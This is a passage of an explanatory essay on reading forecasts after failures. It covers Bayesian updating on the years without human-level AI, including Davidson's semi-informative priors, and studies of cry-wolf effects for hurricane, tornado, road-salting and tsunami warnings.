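People find this very difficult. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. None of the students produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 recognized that the overall chance falls while the immediate chance rises. In about two thirds of the answers, students held one of the two chances constant. One student compared the desk to a lottery, in which earlier draws make no difference. Falk and colleagues suspected that introductory statistics courses contributed to the errors, because students learn that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one and then apply that lesson to the desk problem.

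When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, many more students solved the problem. In a survey of 109 students, 44% correctly worked out the overall chance and 67% correctly worked out the chance for the next drawer. None of them then solved the bus problem.

The post *Hope Function*, by the person who transcribed the chapter for the web, applies the drawers to AI by imagining that someone checks each year whether AI has arrived. According to the post, this answers a common scoffing criticism of past technological forecasts.

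Suppose each drawer stands for a decade. A forecaster starts out 80% sure that human-level AI will arrive within the next eight decades, with every decade equally likely. That gives even odds of arrival within 50 years. Forty years then pass without AI. It now takes three more decades to reach even odds, so the even-odds date has moved from year 50 to year 70. The forecaster has only followed the rules of probability, though a critic could call this moving the goalposts. Arrival within the next ten years is also more likely than it was at the start.

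The result depends heavily on the 20% the forecaster set aside for being wrong. Falk and colleagues describe a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust makes him more confident about the next one, and he would have no reason to doubt his theory unless all six were empty. Someone equally certain that AI will arrive by 2060 would treat every year without it as evidence that it must be getting close. The arithmetic would be correct, but the initial certainty would be a mistake.

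The chance of success in the next drawer also rises only if the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has checked and picks one at random each time. After four failed searches, her overall chance of success has fallen from 80% to 70%, and her chance on the next attempt from 10% to just under 9%. Whether the quiet years make AI more or less likely to arrive next year therefore depends on which kind of search AI research resembles. If researchers are working through a finite list of obstacles, each one they clear brings the end closer. But if the chance of a breakthrough is unknown and the same every year, the listener should lower their estimate of it a little after each year without one.

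Muehlhauser and Salamon made the second assumption in a 2012 footnote, which is reproduced in the online transcript of the chapter by Falk and colleagues. They treated each year as the toss of a coin with an unknown weighting. If the yearly chance of AI were 10%, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. If the yearly chance were 1%, 56 years without it would be unsurprising. Those years are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they barely help distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

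### Counting one fact twice

The fact that human-level AI does not yet exist lowers the probability that creating it is easy, and the same fact proves that everyone who predicted it by a date that has now passed was wrong. Someone who knows that human-level AI did not exist in 2026 can already deduce that a forecast of 1980 failed, so they learn nothing more about how long AI takes to create from hearing about the failure. They do learn that somebody was willing to predict 1980, which bears on how far to trust similar people.

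Suppose a listener has already allowed for the 70 years without success and puts the chance of human-level AI in the next decade at 10%. A new forecaster then predicts it within the decade. The listener remembers that ten failed forecasts reduce the expected chance for a named date from 50% to 8%, and so cuts the 10% in the same proportion, to 1.7%. This counts the 70 years twice, once directly and once through the forecasts that failed during them. It also means that a new prediction of AI lowers the listener's credence well below the base-rate floor.

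In Bayes' rule, the quiet years belong in the odds before the forecast, and the forecasters' record belongs in the likelihood ratio. If the new forecast would have a likelihood ratio of 4 without the old failures, it would raise the listener's credence from 10% to 31%. If the old failures reduce the ratio to 1.5, credence rises to 14%. If they reduce it to 1, credence stays at 10%.

A listener can also double count past failures by adjusting a forecast that already accounts for them. If a researcher would have said 40% on the technical evidence but says 20% because earlier researchers were too optimistic, it would be a mistake to halve the answer again for the same reason. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes a related problem, in which a decision maker consults experts whose opinions depend on shared information. Listeners can ask AI forecasters what they have already allowed for,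 but few published dates come with that information.

### Davidson's estimate from the years without AI

The 10% in that example was arbitrary. Davidson tried to calculate what figure the years without success would justify, without using any forecasts of AI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only what resources went into the research each year and that it had not yet succeeded. Success meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

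By Laplace's rule, the 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020 implied a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given the founders of the field in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and a starting point that is too optimistic makes the later estimates too high as well.

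His replacement lets the user choose the starting point:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, n is the number of failures since, and v controls how firmly the user holds the initial estimate. After 100 failures, an initial estimate of 1/100 would drop to 1/110 with v = 10, to 1/200 with v = 1, and to 1/1,100 with v = 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/110 was much too small and the drop to 1/1,100 much too large, and mostly used v = 1. With that value, a first-trial probability of 1/N means even odds of success within the first N − 1 years.

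To choose N, he compared AGI with other achievements. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and succeeded in building, which took a median of 75 years, and he tried to allow for having picked successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year. He also considered how rarely inventions transform work and society, and how many breakthroughs the world would see if every ambitious field received equally generous odds. He called all these arguments fairly weak. His best guess was 1/300, and he favored a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

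With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 4.2%. The last column below gives Davidson's results for other starting points, and the two middle columns follow from his formula.

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Reduction due to the failures | AGI by 2036 |
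|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 56% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 1/3,064 | 2% | 0.52% |

The failures make a large difference only to people who began as optimists. Someone who always thought AGI would take many centuries has seen nothing surprising, so they have little reason to change their estimate. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. A person could put the probability of AGI by then much below 5% only if they believed, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

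Davidson also tried defining a trial by growth in inputs to AI research instead of by calendar year. He counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers and, separately, each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the years to 2036. His central estimates were 8% using researchers and 15% using computing power, though the second was higher partly because its count started later.

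For his overall estimate, Davidson gave a 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifted weight toward the possibilities that made the failures so far least surprising. This is a form of hierarchical model that weighs competing accounts of AI research instead of competing forecasters. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

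Six more years have passed since the end of 2020. In the calendar-year version, they count as six more failures, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in that time. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these failures lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because fewer years are left.

Davidson's method leaves out all evidence about how close AGI is and how quickly researchers are approaching it. He acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence available. He thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of 2021 were not nearly as capable as AGI. As systems improve, the same omission could make the probabilities too low. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, treats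 such an estimate as a starting point that evidence about AI itself can raise or lower.

Later forecasters mostly raised Davidson's probability estimate. The research group Epoch AI asked its staff to weight forecasting models by how much they trusted them. Among models based on broad historical comparisons, Davidson's had the highest average weight, 0.28, although one staff member gave it 0.5 and another 0.08. The top weight overall, 0.50, went to a model by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power AI would need. Its median date was 2052, while the median in Davidson's model was later than 2100. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, gave a median of 2043 based on their own judgment. Epoch thought most such judgments probably drew on recent AI progress and research trends, which would explain much of the gap.

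Others have questioned whether the starting number means anything. Epoch's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is his calendar-year result for 2036. A commenter on the explainer's LessWrong copy went further and called the approach "useless," arguing that there was never a clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. This objection seriously weakens the 4.2%, which could have been 12% or 0.5% with a different starting number. It weakens Davidson's point about failures less, since anyone who starts with a low probability, for whatever reason, has little to learn from a few decades without success.

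In hindsight, shorter forecasts have also looked better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's expected dates for AGI had been badly wrong, and gave Cotra's estimate as the main example. One commenter agreed that Cotra's dates had been too late. The commenter recalled that Davidson's 2021 priors had pointed to significantly later dates still, but that a later Davidson report, which modeled the growth of computing power in detail, had implied significantly earlier ones.

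Even that report may have been too cautious. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2025 assessment by John Crox of Davidson's later model. Crox found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). He did not assess the 2021 priors, but the version of them that counts increases in computing power as trials needs similar projections. Faster growth means that more trials have already failed and that more will take place by 2036. When the first-trial probability is low, the additional failures lower the probability of success by 2036 only slightly, and the additional attempts raise it by more.

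## Hurricane and tornado warnings

Storms come every year, so researchers can compare people who have lived through many false alarms with people who have lived through few. They can't do this for human-level AI, which can arrive only once. Storm studies show whether false alarms make people trust warnings less in practice, and how well people know the false alarm record, but they can't settle what people ought to believe.

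### Evacuating before the track is certain

Officials have to order a hurricane evacuation before anyone knows exactly where the storm will land, because clearing a coast takes time. Hilton Head, an island town in South Carolina, has only one road out. In the mid-1980s, American forecasts made three days ahead missed the point of landfall by about 350 miles on average, according to LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The average error later fell to about 100 miles, which can still mean landfall in a different state from the one forecast.

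When evacuations began for Hurricane Dorian in 2019, forecasters expected it to stay offshore but were not sure. Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019) reported that a shift of a few dozen miles in its path could have brought it onto land. It was the fourth storm in four years that some residents had to flee.

An invented example shows why this happens even when forecasters do their job well. Suppose they know that a hurricane will hit somewhere along 300 miles of coast, with every stretch equally at risk, and cause dangerous flooding along 50 miles. If officials evacuate the whole coast, about five in six residents will leave unnecessarily. After four such storms, nearly half the residents will have left four times without needing to, so their personal false alarm ratio will be 100% even though every forecast was correct.

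### South Carolina after Bertha and Fran

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead, and South Carolina suffered mostly wind damage. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began interviewing residents to find out whether the false alarms had affected their decisions. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes the results.

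Interviewers spoke to 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. They asked people what had convinced them to leave or stay, which sources of information they considered reliable, and whether they would evacuate for another hurricane.

Evacuation rose from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran, and 76% of residents made the same choice both times. When asked about the next hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend, 21% said they would stay, and about a third said they would leave. Only a few of those who planned to stay blamed false alarms, although one complained that government leaders had "cried wolf too often." More of them planned to stay because they thought their homes were safe. Of those who planned to stay, 81% had stayed for both storms, so most had not made an unnecessary trip that could have discouraged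 them from evacuating again.

Dow concluded that the earlier false alarm had played only a minor role. The reasons people gave are better evidence for this than the rise in evacuation, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have evacuated if Bertha had not come first. The study had no comparison group of similar residents who had not experienced the earlier false alarm.

Trust in officials looked weaker than willingness to leave. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow thought officials had lost a good deal of credibility, but without a survey from before the storms, it is hard to tell how much of that loss the false alarms caused. Unlike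 the villagers in Aesop's fable, who could not check for the wolf, people who distrusted the governor could still look at the storm's strength and path for themselves.

An earlier review of hurricane evacuations, published by Baker in 1991, also found that the great majority of people who had evacuated unnecessarily once would still leave in later threats. Past experience of hurricanes did not predict well who would leave. Hearing an official evacuation order, or believing that one had heard it, more than doubled the likelihood of leaving in most places. Some of this consistency must come from differences between people, since someone who lives in a mobile home on low ground has good reason to leave every time, even after a false alarm.

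More recent behavior is harder to interpret. During Dorian, an emergency manager estimated that between 15% and 40% of residents had left the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach, according to the public broadcaster SCETV. These figures are lower than those for Fran, perhaps because several years of repeated evacuations had tired people out, or because Dorian was forecast to stay offshore. The figures are also not comparable, since Dorian's are an official's estimate for whole zones and Fran's come from a survey of shoppers.

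Bertha and Fran were near misses: they came close to the warned place or time, or arrived weaker than forecast. In the four years up to 1999, six hurricanes narrowly missed South Carolina and landed within 100 miles north of Myrtle Beach. A resident deciding whether evacuating had been worthwhile could reasonably call each one a false alarm. But a near miss should count much less against the forecasters than a warning issued when there was no storm. If three-day forecasts are typically off by 100 miles, we should expect even a good forecaster's record to include hurricanes that landed 80 miles up the coast.

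### Tornado casualties and local false alarms

Tornado warnings come minutes ahead rather than days, and most people can shelter where they are. According to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), National Weather Service data show that 74% of tornado warnings were false alarms in the five years to January 2014, barely lower than the 76% in 2003. A warning therefore meant roughly a one in four chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. That was far higher than on an ordinary day, though the chance of a tornado hitting any one house was much smaller.

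Forecasters have since tried to issue fewer false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) noted in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the false-alarm ratio had fallen since 2012, but so had the share of tornadoes with a warning and the length of notice. The economist Kevin Simmons said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasters' skill had not changed, but they were waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

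Simmons thought this worthwhile because of a study he had done with Daniel Sutter, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether more people died where recent false alarms had been more common. They controlled for other influences on casualties, including the tornado's intensity, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice people had.

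When the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The exact figures depended on the size of the area and the length of the period used to calculate the ratio.

Casualty records are the most worrying evidence of a cry-wolf effect because they do not depend on what people remember or say they would do. But they do not show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with high false alarm ratios may also have sturdier or flimsier housing, worse roads or more tornadoes at night, and a regression can adjust only for differences that researchers measure.

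### What people know and what they do

Surveys offer some evidence of how false alarms could lead to deaths. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. The study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do during a real warning.

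Trainor and colleagues instead asked people whether they had recently taken shelter, looked for more information, protected their property or done nothing. They completed 804 telephone interviews with households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, finishing within a month of each event. They compared the answers with the official false alarm ratio in each person's county over about three years and with how common the person thought false alarms were.

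Most people surveyed thought false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. People in counties with higher official ratios gave much the same answers as everyone else once the researchers allowed for other factors.

People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to act. Where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. These percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Trainor and colleagues reported. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were made no detectable difference to whether they acted. Trainor and colleagues described their result as the first direct quantitative evidence linking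 the false alarm ratio to protective behavior, but urged caution in interpreting it.

In the summer of 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 adults online in 12 southeastern states and matched their postal codes to five years of county warning records. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false alarms. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

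Respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. Lim and colleagues took this as a perceived false alarm ratio of 39%, less than half the actual ratio. This comparison is loose because "frequent" need not mean a share of warnings. Someone whose county gets two or three tornado warnings a year could reasonably call false alarms infrequent even if every warning was false. But the ratings had essentially no correlation with the county's record, which would be surprising if people were keeping a rough tally.

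The county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. Lim and colleagues called this puzzling. Acting on warnings may make people more aware of false alarms, because someone who goes down to the basement every time is more likely to notice that nothing happened than someone who ignores the warnings.

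Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. While 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% said it would make them more critical and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. These answers can be consistent, since a person can check the radar and still take shelter.

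| Study | How researchers measured false alarms | How they measured response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | Trust and stated intentions | Less trust and weaker intentions |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio and perceived frequency | Actions reported within a month | Less action where the official ratio was higher; no effect of perceived frequency |
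| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio and perceived frequency | Past actions reported online | No effect of the official ratio; slightly more action where perceived frequency was higher |

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The conflict between the two surveys of past action is probably not due to chance. Lim and colleagues had enough respondents to detect an effect of the official false alarm ratio in the Southeast as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found elsewhere.

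Differences between regions are a more plausible explanation. Trainor and colleagues drew their interviews from 17 events, each in one county, so they had at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. Answers from people in the same county are also not fully independent evidence. The events included false alarms in Tulsa and Denver, violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma, and an unwarned tornado in the Bronx. The analysis did not adjust for the strength of the storm, and people may have sheltered more in some counties because the danger was more obvious. Lim and colleagues controlled for each respondent's state, which removed many regional differences, but their respondents recalled tornadoes from any time in the past.

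*Thinking Outside the Polygon*, an analysis of Oklahoma survey data on two storm systems in 2016, reports that people seldom missed warnings for their own area but surprisingly often thought they had received warnings that forecasters had issued only for somewhere else. People who make this mistake may remember a false alarm that never happened. Others forget real false alarms, and the weather service does not normally tell the public afterward that a warning was false.

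This makes the result from Trainor and colleagues odd, because it is unclear how a county's false alarm ratio could affect what residents do if they don't know it. Residents might get into the habit of ignoring warnings without ever forming an opinion about the ratio. Or the ratio might be correlated with something else about the county that affects their response. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a cry-wolf effect.

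Residents and forecasters also disagree about what a false alarm is. The weather service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or period, or if nobody can confirm that there was one. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them suspected lies. About 7% thought of tests or broken sirens. The weather service could therefore count a warning as false when a tornado hits the next county, while some residents see a lucky escape or a good forecast.

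The burden of responding matters too. Hurricane evacuees may need lodging, time off work and a way home through heavy traffic, while sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour. By the cost–loss rule, a more burdensome response requires a more credible warning. Even short interruptions add up across a country. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that from 1996 to 2004, when forecasters warned whole counties at a time, people spent 234 million person-hours under warnings each year, worth $2.7 billion.

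The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is stronger for tornadoes than for hurricanes, even though hurricane false alarms are more disruptive. People may forgive a hurricane false alarm more easily because they can follow the storm on television for days and see where it went, whereas people who shelter after a tornado warning often see only rain.

People can reasonably respond less to tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. If 70% of one county's warnings are false and 90% of another's are, a warning means a 30% chance of a tornado in the first county and a 10% chance in the second. A resident of the second county should be less worried by a warning, though sheltering may still be worthwhile at 10%. Responding less becomes a mistake if people don't shelter when the danger is still high enough to justify it.

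The evidence fits a modest cry-wolf effect for tornadoes better than a collapse in trust. It does not settle what forecasters should do in borderline cases, where Lim and colleagues advised issuing the warning and Simmons saw merit in holding back. I give the casualty study more weight than a survey that did not find an effect, because the casualty study counted deaths over 19 years, but neither can show what would happen if one county changed its policy.

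### Stating the probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms in a computer game about winter roads while keeping everything else the same (LeClerc's dissertation gives the details). They analyzed the decisions of 354 students, each playing the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore the cheaper choice whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

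Each night most students saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt the roads. The computer advised salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of each group also saw the chance of freezing. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). The number of missed freezes below follows from LeClerc's counts.

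| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Overall, students trusted advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, so the cry-wolf effect appeared under controlled conditions. But their trust was a poor guide to which advice was useful. They trusted the 40% advice slightly more than the 20% advice, although following the 40% advice exactly would have left them with nothing, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Following the 20% advice exactly would have left them with $15,000.

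Roulston and Smith suggested that a higher warning threshold might keep an audience's trust. In a later test, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But the false alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%, so this was a weak test of the effect of a large reduction.

Across all four thresholds, stating the probability improved decisions, made students more likely to follow the advice and raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74, which was still low. The gain in trust did not follow the number of false alarms, so it is not clear that stating the probability protected trust from them. Trust was about 0.4 points higher with the probability at the 20% and 40% thresholds, but less than 0.1 points higher at the 10% and 30% thresholds.

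Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used another laboratory game to compare firm recommendations with stated probabilities, and found that probabilities persuaded more people to take the precaution. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for firm recommendations because they conveyed a certainty that the forecaster did not have. Giving a recommendation together with a probability kept most of the benefits of both. Explaining how the risk had led to the recommendation, without giving the probability, helped little.

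Giving a probability also lets listeners judge the record fairly. In the salting game, the chance of freezing averaged 29% and the roads froze on 30% of nights, so the forecasts were about right on average. A student who saw only the 20% advice would have counted 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations. The underlying forecasts were the same, but only students who saw the probabilities could tell that freezing had been unlikely on most of those nights.

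Probabilities can also make people too relaxed about unlikely dangers, because a 20% chance sounds low even when the possible loss is large enough to justify acting. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile at any chance above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature.

LeClerc proposed comparing the forecast odds of an event with its usual odds. If temperatures below 0°F occur on 4% of winter nights and tonight's chance is 35%, tonight's odds are about 13 times the usual odds. This ratio plays the same part as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because it is the factor by which the forecast multiplies the base-rate odds. People still need the 35% to decide what to do. LeClerc noted that, because even 13 times a tiny risk may be small, patients who hear only relative risks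 can become overcautious.

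## Tsunami warnings

Forecasters often have to issue a tsunami warning before anyone has measured a wave, whereas they can watch a hurricane for days before it reaches land. Until this century they judged the danger mostly from the earthquake. They have since put instruments in the deep ocean and changed the wording of some warnings, so anyone who judges a new warning by past false alarms has to check whether those alarms came from the same system.

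### Estimating a wave from an earthquake

Seismic waves travel more than ten times as fast as tsunamis, so forecasters can detect an earthquake before its tsunami reaches land. In Japan they may have only minutes to issue a warning if the earthquake is nearby. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes how the agency issues its first warning about three minutes after a large earthquake. The agency simulated tsunamis from earthquakes of many sizes and locations in advance and stored the results. When a large earthquake occurs, its computers estimate the location and magnitude, find the closest stored case, and look up the expected wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast.

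Three minutes is too short to measure the largest earthquakes. The agency's quick estimate of magnitude relies on shaking with a period of up to about five seconds. An earthquake above magnitude 8 produces larger slow waves than a smaller earthquake but almost the same fast waves, so the quick estimate is too low. Moment magnitude, which includes the slow waves, avoids this problem but takes around 15 minutes to calculate.

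The size of a tsunami depends on how much water the seafloor displaces, so even an accurate earthquake magnitude is not enough to predict it. *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015) describes an 1896 earthquake in Japan that shook the ground only weakly but caused a tsunami that reached heights of up to 38 meters on the coast and killed 22,000 people. A strong earthquake that moves the seafloor sideways may produce hardly any tsunami.

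Tide gauges measure real waves, but the shape of the coast and harbor distorts the readings. A gauge also reports a wave only once it has reached a shore, and the wave may destroy the gauge. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) therefore began developing deep-ocean sensors in the 1990s. *The NTHMP Tsunameter Network*, by González, Bernard and colleagues, describes these sensors. A pressure recorder on the seafloor detects the passing wave and sends a signal by sound to a buoy, which relays it by satellite. According to NOAA's *Tsunamis*, the recorder can detect a wave half an inch high.

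The sensors soon proved useful. On November 17, 2003, an American center issued a warning for Alaska after an earthquake, then canceled it 65 minutes later, shortly after a sensor recorded a maximum wave of 2 centimeters. The network had six stations at the time, and NOAA had expanded it to 39 by 2008.

### How often Pacific warnings were false

Bernard and Titov, both NOAA scientists, put the "false alarm rate" of the older Pacific warning system at 75%, counting an evacuation as a false alarm if the tsunami did not flood the land. Under the weather service's definitions, this is a false alarm ratio because it is a share of evacuations. The figure is for the system of seismometers and tide gauges that operated before 2004, but Bernard and Titov do not say which years it covers. Training slides on the website OceanExpert give the equivalent figure for Hawaii as 3 of 4 evacuations, which could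 mean 75% of evacuations or three out of exactly four.

Counting warnings instead of evacuations gives a worse result. *U.S. Tsunami Preparedness* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that none of the 16 warnings issued to states since 1982 was followed by a destructive tsunami on American shores. Most of those warnings were for local tsunamis, which leave little time to check. Neither figure is enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because neither includes the earthquakes for which forecasters correctly issued no warning.

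A false alarm ratio of 75% still leaves a one in four chance of flooding. In 1996 Hawaii estimated that one false alarm would cost it about $58 million. Under the cost–loss rule, an evacuation at that cost is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $233 million in losses in a flood. That threshold is high if only property is counted, but much easier to meet if lives are included.

A false alarm wastes money, but it can also have benefits that the public may not see. In 1986 officials evacuated Waikiki and sent all state employees home, which left cars gridlocked inside the evacuation zones. The tsunami arrived when predicted but did not flood the land. Bernard and Titov write that the episode cost Hawaii about $41 million, enraged the public and damaged the credibility of later warnings. The gridlock also showed that the evacuation plan could have trapped people in the path of a real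 flood, and the false alarm prompted NOAA to start the research that led to flood forecasts from deep-ocean measurements.

### Hilo in 1960

In May 1960 an earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami toward Hilo, a town on the island of Hawaii. *An examination of hazard communication logs and public response* (Johnston, Bird and colleagues) reports that residents had over 12 hours' notice of a possible large tsunami, and that sirens sounded more than four hours before it arrived. The tsunami still killed 61 people in Hilo, according to *Surviving a Tsunami* (Atwater, Cisternas and colleagues).

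Hilo's history does not fit the cry-wolf effect well. A tsunami in 1946 killed 96 people in the town without warning. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a federal agency, then set up a warning system for Hawaii. *50 Years of PMEL Tsunami Research and Development* (Bernard, Meinig and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's warnings in 1952 and 1957 both preceded real tsunamis. A resident who counted only those two warnings and applied Laplace's rule would have given the next one a 75% chance of being right.

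Residents may have counted false alarms differently. The 1952 tsunami wrecked piers and beached boats but killed nobody in Hawaii, according to NOAA. The 1957 tsunami reached 10 meters somewhere on the island of Hawaii, where Hilo is, but a resident whose own street stayed dry both times could have remembered both warnings as false alarms.

Roy Lachman, Maurice Tatsuoka and William Bonk of the University of Hawaii studied 327 people affected by the 1960 disaster. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Lost in Translation*, they concluded in a 1961 *Science* paper that the prediction was adequate, but that the death toll was needlessly high because people had trouble interpreting the warning. People who hear a siren can know that something is wrong without knowing whether to leave now, wait for another signal or turn on the radio. Someone who heard it four hours ahead and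 waited for instructions may have trusted the forecast completely.

*Volcano Watch*, a US Geological Survey column, offers another explanation. Many of the dead had stayed on the Waiakea peninsula, which had suffered little damage in 1946, even though that tsunami was larger overall. In 1960 the water in Hilo Bay rose to 35 feet, compared with 3 to 17 feet elsewhere. Those who stayed had wrongly inferred from one tsunami that the peninsula was safe. This was not a cry-wolf effect, because nobody had issued a warning in 1946.

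The evidence supports the ambiguous siren and the misleading memory of 1946 better than it supports distrust caused by false alarms. It cannot rule out distrust, however, because researchers could interview only survivors.

### Japan in 2010 and 2011

In February 2010, another Chilean earthquake led Japanese forecasters to warn of a major tsunami, but the waves that arrived were smaller than forecast. On March 11, 2011, a far larger tsunami struck northeastern Japan and left about 20,000 people dead or missing. The forecasts issued that day gave people a reason to delay evacuating that was separate from any distrust left by the 2010 warning.

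The earthquake struck at 14:46. The table shows how the Japan Meteorological Agency's height estimates changed in the three worst-hit prefectures.

| Time | New evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Quick magnitude estimate of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Rapid rise at a buoy 10 km offshore | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | More data from buoys and coastal gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

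The true magnitude was 9.0, meaning the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.9. The agency accepted the lower figure partly because researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. It then tried to calculate the moment magnitude, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the seismometers it needed. Water marks at Ofunato, in Iwate, later showed that the tsunami had reached 16 meters, more than five times the first estimate.

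Many people never received the corrected forecasts. In the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*, a disaster official in Iwaki, where about 460 residents died, said many people had not heard the broadcasts and many went back after the first wave. The agency concluded in its own review that the low estimates may have convinced some people that the seawalls would hold. It thought that announcing early measurements, such as a first wave of 0.2 meters, may also have delayed or interrupted evacuations.

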